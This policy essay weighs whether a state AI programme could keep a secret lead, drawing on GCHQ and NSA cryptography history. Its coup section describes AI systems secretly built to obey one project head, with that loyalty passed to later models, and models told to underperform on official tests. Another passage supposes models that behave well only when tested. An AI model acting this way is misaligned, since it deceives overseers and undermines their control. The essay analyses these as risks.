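Knowledge spreads even when nobody steals it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how researchers gossip, change jobs and reconstruct a rival's methods from public clues. It also suggests a "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's breakthrough convinces others that they can do the same. A state programme could restrict gossip and job changes, but if its results became visible, rivals would still learn that the approach works.

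Theft could end a lead overnight. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner accepts that strict security would slow research, perhaps by 10%, but argues that it is better to work at 90% of the normal pace and keep the national advantage than to lose all of it to spies. He is right if the security works, but if a determined state would get the model weights anyway, the leader would slow its research and still lose its lead.

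An AI that thinks of a thousand times as many experiments still has to run them on the same chips. The limits are tighter outside computing, since new aircraft need test flights and new drugs need trials in patients. *Against racing to AGI* argues that even an intelligence explosion would probably not give one country a decisive advantage, partly because rivals could attack the leading project or threaten to. How well such attacks would work depends on whether AI helps hackers more than it helps defenders, which nobody knows yet.

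Based on evidence from 2026, a government could plausibly hold a lead of 6 to 12 months. A four-year lead would probably require AI research to speed up sharply and the leader to keep its secrets while that happened.

### A secret lead in cryptography

Cryptography was one of Hanson's examples of a technology that governments could not hold back, but agencies kept important discoveries to themselves for years. Until the 1970s, it seemed that two people who wanted to send each other secret messages had to agree on a secret key beforehand. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British agency GCHQ, argued in a classified report that they did not. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method, which relied on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers. In 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a key in public.

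Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same idea as Williamson's in 1976. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found a version of Cocks's method, now called RSA after their initials. GCHQ had been two to four years ahead of them but did not say so publicly until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

GCHQ seems to have gained very little from its lead, because the methods needed more computing power than it could easily spare. Outsiders turned the same ideas into products that now protect online payments. Diffie and Hellman also proposed digital signatures, which let a reader check who wrote a message. GCHQ's researchers do not appear to have thought of these. Secrecy delayed civilian use by at most a few years, but the three British mathematicians went without credit for two decades.

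The second case lasted much longer. In the mid-1970s IBM designed a cipher that the US government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. In 1974 IBM's designers had discovered differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker encrypts pairs of messages with carefully chosen differences and works out the key from how the results differ. The NSA already knew the technique and asked IBM to keep it secret. IBM agreed, and arranged the tables inside DES to resist the attack. Eli Biham and Shamir published the technique in 1990, and one of the IBM designers, Don Coppersmith, told the story in 1994.

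Civilians therefore used a cipher that was stronger than they knew. Because IBM and the NSA would not explain the tables, many people suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness in them. The NSA had also pressed for a short key, and in 1998 a civil liberties group built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days. Designers elsewhere didn't have the stronger tables, and nobody warned them about the technique. Biham and Shamir used it to break FEAL, a Japanese cipher first published in 1987. Outsiders still don't know whose messages the NSA read with it during those 16 years.

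Even the NSA's knowledge appears to have had gaps. In 1993 the Japanese researcher Mitsuru Matsui published linear cryptanalysis, a different attack that the DES tables resisted much less well.

These cases show that a state can stay years ahead of the public on ideas that fit on a few sheets of paper. A better way to train AI might be just as short to write down, and a state could keep it secret in the same way. To benefit from it, though, the state would need a large computing site and many more people. GCHQ's experience also suggests that an agency can have an idea first and still leave others to use it.

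### What civilian researchers would lose

Even a national project much smaller than the one Epoch has imagined would leave hospitals, universities and ordinary businesses with fewer chips and fewer of the people best able to use them. Civilians might benefit later, as they did from the Manhattan Project. In August 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, the reactor at Oak Ridge began supplying radioactive isotopes for civilian research, and the first shipment went to a cancer hospital in St Louis.

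Secrecy laws would probably have a limited effect on AI research. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the US government forbid an inventor to disclose what is in a patent application, and in recent years more than 5,000 such orders have been in force. But AI companies can keep a training method secret without applying for a patent. A state programme would rely more on classifying its own work, because attempts to silence outside researchers would face the constitutional objections that the NSA faced over cryptography.

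Classification could delay the release of important safety findings. If a secret programme discovered that a common training method teaches models to behave well only when they are being tested, officials might keep this quiet for fear of revealing how their own models work. Companies would then go on using the method, much as the designers of FEAL published a cipher that the NSA knew how to attack. The programme could publish the warning without the details, but outsiders would have to take it on trust, and many probably would not, judging by the arguments over the DES tables.

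The public would also get new models later. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, a six-month delay would leave people with models that can handle tasks about a third as long as the best models can. Foreign competitors would limit how long a government could hold a model back. If Chinese companies keep releasing open models about six months behind the frontier, Americans could download one of those instead, with fewer safeguards than an American company would have provided.

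### Security flaws and the incentive to strike

A state with the best AI model for hacking would find flaws in software that its own citizens use. It could report them to the software's makers, which would also protect its rivals, or keep them secret and use them for spying. The NSA reportedly used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years. Someone stole the tool that exploited it, and attackers then used that tool in the WannaCry attack of May 2017, which disrupted hospitals across England. AI could find many more flaws, so states would face this choice far more often.

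Reporting a flaw is also becoming riskier. The makers of the Firefox web browser publish changes to its code before users receive the update. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model six months behind the frontier, had turned these published fixes into working attacks on six versions of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. A government that told companies about thousands of flaws at once would therefore also have to help them deliver the repairs quickly.

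Restricting access to the strongest models gives defenders some time. In 2026, American companies put safeguards against hacking on the public versions of their leading models, and switched those safeguards off for tests by UK AISI and CAISI. UK AISI regards the four to seven months before open models catch up as time for defenders to prepare. Once open models catch up, attacks may also be much cheaper. One full attempt at UK AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with the closed models it compared and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, though V4 Pro did not get as far.

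A large lead could also give a rival a reason to strike before the lead grew further, which is the danger behind mutual assured AI malfunction. Few governments would risk a war over a six-month lead they expected to close, but they might if they believed the leader was about to get years ahead. Secrecy makes that belief harder to correct if it is wrong.

### Exclusive access and the risk of a coup

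The secrecy that protects a powerful model from foreign spies also keeps it from most of a country's own legislators, judges and journalists. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry that a few company executives or officials could gain sole use of the most capable systems and use them to seize power, even in an established democracy.

Their argument starts from the fact that every ruler so far has needed other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can resign, and workers can strike. AI systems that replaced these people could obey one person. A head of government could insist on such loyalty openly, or the head of an AI project could have it built in secretly, so that systems that seemed to serve the army would take orders from the project head. Each generation of AI could then build the same hidden loyalty into the next.

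Exclusive access makes both easier. Many employees of an AI company now use its newest models, and the public gets them some months later. Davidson and colleagues expect this to change as models become more dangerous and as AI replaces the researchers who now need access. A handful of people could then have the best advice on strategy, hacking and weapons, while those meant to supervise them had much weaker AI or none. Those with access might also tell a model to do badly on official tests, to hide its abilities from everyone else.

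All of this depends on AI far beyond today's. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between a million and ten billion copies of a system that matched a person. The upper figure is 10,000 times the lower one, so the forecast is very uncertain. They think the danger exists in companies as well as governments, so leaving AI in private hands would not remove it. But they consider it significantly greater when a single project is ahead of all the others, and a state AGI programme might well become that project.

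They want developers to give several independent groups access to the best models, and governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier. They would avoid a single national project unless it was needed to reduce other risks. These measures conflict with keeping a long lead, because each additional group with access is another target for spies. A government could reduce the conflict by giving inspectors from its legislature and courts full use of the models without letting them copy the weights. That would protect secrecy less than excluding them entirely, but the people checking the project would have AI as good as the project's own.

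### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Some people want a long lead so that they can slow down. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin to make superintelligence safe, while a lead of one or two months would leave none. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, he writes that "every month of lead will matter for safety too." A commenter on an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of an AI takeover at perhaps 20% if Anthropic were three months ahead, and substantially lower if it were two or three years ahead and used the time well.

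*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) defines the time available as the number of months the leader could stop completely and still be ahead. Its model assumes that the follower is six months behind. If the follower kept going at the leader's former pace, the leader could stop only once, for about six months. Its lead would then be gone, and any remaining safety work would have to be done in a close race. Two countries that agreed to stop together would not have this limit, but each would need to be able to check that the other had stopped.

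Extra time helps safety only if researchers know how to use it. They can do some work while training is paused, such as testing whether a finished model deceives its users. But a pause would not help much with problems that may not appear until someone builds a more capable model.

A government may also have to take risks to get the lead. *Against racing to AGI* warns that an intelligence explosion makes loss of control more likely because development becomes faster and less cautious. A country that relied on automated research to get two years ahead might pass through the most dangerous period before it had any time to spare. Export controls avoid this problem because they increase the lead by slowing the follower, but they may also convince the follower that it is in a race.

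A government with a lead might not use it for safety. The Manhattan Project continued after its scientists learned that Germany had no bomb, and Zilan Qian of GovAI, a research organisation, doubts that the United States would behave differently. Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks fear of losing really drives American policy, and bigger leads have not reduced that fear. Even when tests show China months behind, people cite its electricity, engineers or data as reasons to keep going.

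Those tests call for some caution, since the measured gap for a single model varies from two months to eight. But a government that sincerely wanted a lead for the sake of safety could say in advance how large a lead it needed, which tests would measure it, and what it would stop doing once it had that lead.
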